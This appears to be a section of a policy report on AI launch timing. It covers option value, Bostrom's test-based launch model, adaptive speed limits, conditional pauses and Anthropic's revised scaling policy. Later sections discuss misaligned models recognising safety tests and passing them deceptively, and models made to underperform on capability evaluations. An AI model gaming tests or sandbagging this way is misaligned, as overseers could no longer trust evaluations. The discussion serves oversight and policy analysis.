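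An input can also change the remaining risk a great deal without changing the recommended number of months. At a zero-lead risk of 25 percent, the project should use all 12 months whether k is 0.02 or 0.14, but the remaining risk is 20 percent if k is 0.02 and 5 percent if k is 0.14. A government deciding how much computing power to move to safety research, or whether to seek more time, therefore needs a good estimate of k even when the length of the lead is settled.

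## Revising the lead as evidence arrives

A project learns while it waits, and may find that it planned too many months or too few. A plan that responds to evidence can do at least as well as a fixed lead, because the project can ignore what it learns. The responsive plan does better whenever some possible result would change the decision.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists first studied this problem for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental harm is often a reason to restrict an activity. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the simplest version of the argument. An owner decides in each of two periods whether to preserve a piece of land or develop it. Development is permanent, and the owner learns what each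 use is worth only at the start of the second period. An owner who develops at once cannot use that information, but one who waits can. The benefit of being able to use it is the option value. In terms of losses,

option value = lowest average loss − average of the lowest losses

The first term is the loss when the owner chooses using averages, and the second is the loss when the owner chooses after learning the truth. The difference is never negative.

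Launching a superintelligent system is also irreversible. Suppose, as an invented example, that the launch risk is equally likely to be 5 or 75 percent, and that keeping the system locked up for many years counts as a loss of 20 percentage points. A developer who doesn't know which risk is correct would lock the system up and lose 20 points, because launching it has an average loss of 40. A developer who learns the risk first would launch at 5 percent and lock the system up at 75 percent, for an average loss of (5 + 20)/2 = 12.5 points. The information reduces the average loss by 7.5 points, while each month spent waiting for it is assumed to add only 0.1 points.

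The argument for waiting requires uncertainty, an irreversible action and, as the OECD emphasises, an opportunity to learn more. Waiting has no option value if the developer would do the same thing whatever it learned. Even when waiting has option value, that value may be too small to justify it, and Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that immediate development can still be best after an analyst has counted option value properly. They criticise analysts for often replacing uncertain future benefits with averages, which makes acting now look better than it is.

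Sometimes people can learn only by going ahead, as when an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field contains enough oil. Fisher and Hanemann accept that in such cases the value of information favours some development. How much development it favours depends on how quickly a small amount answers the question. AI safety researchers can learn by studying existing models during a pause, but some dangers may appear only in stronger ones.

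### Launching after tests

Bostrom's results for a known risk give one best delay for each level of risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also models an unknown risk that the developer learns about through tests. When AGI arrives, the risk of launching it is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Safety work then lowers the risk in the same phases as before, with the fastest progress at the start. The developer tests the system each time this work removes another 20 percent of the remaining risk, and the probability that the system fails the test equals its current risk. After each result, the developer updates the probabilities and decides whether to launch or keep working.

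These tests distinguish very dangerous systems from fairly safe ones, but they are poor at separating systems with similar risks. For example, a system with a 10 percent risk passes nine times in ten, and one with a 20 percent risk passes eight times in ten.

In the first scenario, AGI exists now and the slower phase of safety work removes 5 percent of the risk a year. The average wait depends on the true initial risk:

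| True initial risk | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait in years | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 7.3 | 8.6 | 8.9 |

A developer who knew that the risk was 1 percent would launch at once. Here the developer waits 1.4 years to launch even the safest system, because at first they cannot tell it apart from the others.

Bostrom isolates the effect of testing by comparing this developer with one who starts from the same seven possibilities but receives no test results and chooses the best fixed pause. The table shows five of the eight scenarios.

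| Time until AGI, and risk removed per year in the slower phases | Average wait without tests | Average wait with tests | Risk at launch without tests | Risk at launch with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI exists now, 5% | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| AGI exists now, 10% | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| 5 years, 5% | 1.3 years | 3.2 years | 20.2% | 17.3% |
| 5 years, 10% | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1% | 11.5% |
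| 20 years, 10% | 3.6 months | 3.0 months | 4.2% | 4.2% |

Testing lengthens the average wait in three of these scenarios, because developers whose systems keep failing hold them back for years. In the second row, testing shortens the wait by two years. Without tests, the developer has to pause for a long time before launching any system, whereas good test results let it launch the safer-looking ones early. The average risk at launch rises by 1.5 points, but people get the benefits of superintelligence sooner, and the overall outcome is better by Bostrom's measure.

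The improvements are small, raising expected utility by between 0.06 and 3.6 percent. Bostrom attributes this partly to the tests being infrequent and insensitive, and adds that real tests could also show researchers what to fix. In the first scenario, the phases imply tests after about two, seven and 20 months, and then after six years, so a project with a 12-month lead would get only two test results.

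### One update in the illustration

An adviser can use the same kind of test to revise the weights on the five experts. Suppose each starts with a weight of 20 percent. With k at 0.05, safety work removes 20 percent of the risk in about 4.5 months, and the project then runs its first test. If the zero-lead risk is 75 percent, the remaining risk is 60 percent, so the system has a 60 percent chance of failing. The adviser multiplies each weight by the probability that the expert's estimate gives to the actual result, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 100 percent. For a failure, the calculation for this expert is

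new weight = 0.20 × 0.60 / 0.327 ≈ 37 percent

where 0.327 is the overall probability of failure, averaged across the experts.

| Zero-lead risk | Weight before the test | Chance of failing | Weight after a failure | Weight after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 29.6% |
| 5% | 20% | 4% | 2.4% | 28.5% |
| 25% | 20% | 20% | 12.2% | 23.8% |
| 75% | 20% | 60% | 36.7% | 11.9% |
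| 99% | 20% | 79% | 48.4% | 6.2% |
| Average zero-lead risk | 41% | | 79% | 23% |

A failure changes the average more than a pass does because it is the less likely result. If there is no limit on how long the project can take, the best total lead without a test is 60 months. A failure raises it to 73 months, and a pass lowers it to 48. Being able to choose the lead based on the result lowers the expected loss by about 0.4 points, as much as avoiding nearly four months of delay.

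With only 12 months available, the project should use all of them whether the system passes or fails the first test. This holds even if the system passes a second test at nine months, which lowers the average zero-lead risk to 16 percent. At 4.5 months, stopping is best only if the average remaining risk is below 2 percent, and the system would have to pass 17 independent tests in a row to get there.

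The result of the first test can still matter for other decisions. After the full 12 months, the remaining risk would be about 43 percent if the system had failed that test and 12 percent if it had passed. A government that saw a failure would have a much stronger reason to seek an agreement with the rival or to forbid the launch.

A failed test also shifts weight towards experts who may expect little from safety research. If all five experts share a k of 0.05, the next month of work removes 3.1 points of risk after a failure and 0.9 after a pass. With the invented values of k used earlier, which fall to 0.005 for the most pessimistic expert, it removes only 0.9 points after a failure and 0.5 after a pass. On those values, a failed test is a good reason not to launch, but a few more months of work are unlikely to solve the problem.

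### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

A regulator has a harder problem than a company running its own tests, because the company may know more than the regulator and be more willing to take risks. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a rule that works well despite both difficulties. In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and a company chooses at each date how far to scale it up but can never scale it back down. People learn about the technology by scaling it up and by letting time pass, and some side effects become visible only after enough time at a large scale.

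An adaptive speed limit sets a maximum scale for each date. The company pays nothing if it stays below the maximum and faces a prohibitive penalty if it exceeds it. To find the maximum, the regulator works out what it would do if it controlled the technology directly and had only its own information. It chooses a path of scales that never decreases and maximises

expected sum of β^(t−1) × V(t)

where V(t) is society's expected benefit at date t and β, a number below 1, makes later benefits count for less. The maximum for each date depends on what the regulator has learned by then, so good news raises the limit faster and bad news can stop it from rising.

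Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better worst-case result across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences the model allows. The proof assumes that the company learns at least as much as the regulator and is at least as willing to take risks as society, for example because it bears only part of the harm or keeps a large share of the gains.

If the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't, no rule can do better than direct control by the regulator, and the speed limit does equally well. If the company knows more, it may choose to go slower than the limit. Because it is more willing to gamble than society, any evidence that makes it slow down is also a good reason for society to want it to. Letting the company act on its private information within the limit therefore cannot leave society worse off than direct control would.

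If the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the speed limit is also the only one of the rules with this guarantee that the regulator would never want to replace later. Other rules can match the guarantee by adding payments below the limit, but the regulator would eventually do better by changing those payments. The results also hold if the harm becomes fixable over time, perhaps through safety research, and is harder to fix at larger scales.

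The guarantee applies to society's expected benefit, so it does not rule out a catastrophe. It also assumes that the regulator and the company start with the same probability that the technology is harmful. In the illustration, a regulator who started at 0.5 percent and one who started at 99 percent could set very different limits, each giving the best guarantee for that starting probability. The model also leaves out rivals that could overtake the company, so a government with a 12-month lead has to add that constraint itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

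They also think a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because further scaling taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. That outcome illustrates how a pause can hold back learning when people learn mainly by building, though it does not show that scaling was a good gamble at the time.

### Who prolongs a delay and who ends it

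A conditional pause begins when a model reaches a set level of danger or ability and lasts until the developer shows that it can manage the risk. Anthropic adopted a version of this in 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) defined capability levels and the safeguards required for each. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The company itself judged whether it had met the conditions.

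A government can instead use a capability trigger. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive slowing should begin around when AI companies would rather lay off all their human programmers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. From then on, companies might have to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research whose results and code they publish. Auditors would test the companies' internal models, and the government would adjust the shares if capability rose too fast or too slowly.

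The AI Futures Project's preferred long-term plan relies on outside risk assessors. Each would have the same access to a company's systems as an employee and estimate the existential risk from the company's operations over a specific future period. The government would combine the estimates and hold each company to a monthly risk limit. To stay within it, a company might need to decide in advance what to do if a training run produces a more capable model than expected. Outside assessors already examine some companies, but the example the group cites, a report by the evaluator METR, contains no numerical risk estimates.

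| Plan | What prolongs the delay | What ends it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional pause, as Anthropic first promised it | Safeguards are not ready for the next level | Safeguards are ready | The company |
| Capability trigger | Capability rises faster than the government intended | The government eases the limits, perhaps because a rival is about to take the lead | The government, using auditors' measurements |
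| Risk assessors | The estimated risk is above the limit | A strong safety case brings the risk below the limit, or the government relaxes the limit | Assessors estimate the risk and the government sets the limit |

The AI Futures Project would relax the risk limit if China sped up and could tighten it if China adopted similar rules. A delay might therefore end because China sped up, even if the system is no safer. To avoid confusing a change in competition with a change in safety, a government should publish the assessors' risk estimate separately from its decision about the rival.

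The three plans also differ in how easily someone can abuse them. Shares of computing power apply equally to every company, and auditors can check them. Risk estimates depend on judgement, which a government could exploit to punish a company it disliked. The group also worries that assessors who look only at the near future will give companies too little reason to fund long-term safety research.

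### When a pass means little

The update above assumes that dangerous systems are the most likely to fail a test. A capable misaligned system might recognise the test and behave well until it is over. In 2026, system cards, the safety reports that AI companies publish with new models, described models that showed signs of recognising when they were being tested. A model that notices a test isn't necessarily misaligned, but its good behaviour is then weaker evidence of how it will act elsewhere.

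Suppose that, in the illustration, systems with a zero-lead risk of 75 or 99 percent recognise half of the tests they would otherwise fail, and pass them. A pass then lowers the average zero-lead risk from 41 to 34 percent, rather than to the 23 percent it would reach if they recognised none. If they recognise every test, only the safer systems ever fail, so a pass raises the average slightly, to 42 percent, and a failure lowers it to 21 percent. The adviser therefore has to ask how often a dangerous system would pass a test before relying on it. Repeating the test does not help if the system recognises it every time, which is why the 17 passes in the earlier calculation have to be independent.

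Under a capability trigger, companies may also want their models to do badly on tests, because a model that seems weak lets its developer avoid tighter limits. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect deliberate underperformance by training the model further on the tested tasks, to see whether hidden ability emerges, and by using AI to search the company's research for signs that it trained the model to underperform.

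### When nobody acts on the result

Testing has no value if the developer will launch whatever the tests show. Bostrom makes his results conditional on decision-makers being willing and able to change their plans.

Anthropic's pause promise shows how difficult that can be. In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026). Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company removed the requirement to pause or delay training, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the rewrite, notes that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It also acknowledges that Anthropic had let people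 believe the promise was more binding than it was. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

Whichever view is right, a government should not count on a voluntary pause that a company can cancel when competition increases, which is when pausing would hurt the company most. Outside review can make it harder for a company to quietly ignore a bad result, but someone still needs the authority to stop the launch. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, to request external review of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

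### Months that a project cannot regain

Spending a lead is also irreversible, since a project that waits for more evidence cannot get those months back. Option value is therefore a reason both to delay launching and to save some of the lead. In the illustration, three more months of work after the first test reduce risk by about 8.8 points if the system failed and 2.5 if it passed. A project that used its whole lead before testing would have no months left if the system failed, which is when they would reduce risk most.

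Capability triggers can also take effect too late. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone agrees that AI has reached the chosen milestone, it may already have passed more dangerous ones, or the government may have changed its mind. Partly for this reason, all its members want to try moderate limits now, although they disagree about whether to slow down aggressively before the milestone. A trial would give officials practice and set a precedent, so they could act faster when the evidence arrived.

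Clearly failing a safety test could sometimes give the project more time. Bostrom suggests that if the case for extra precautions is strong enough, the rival may agree to halt too. That requires evidence the rival can check for itself, which is easier to provide if the two sides have agreed on the tests beforehand. The project should run its most informative tests early, since a failure in month 12 leaves no time to negotiate before the rival catches up.
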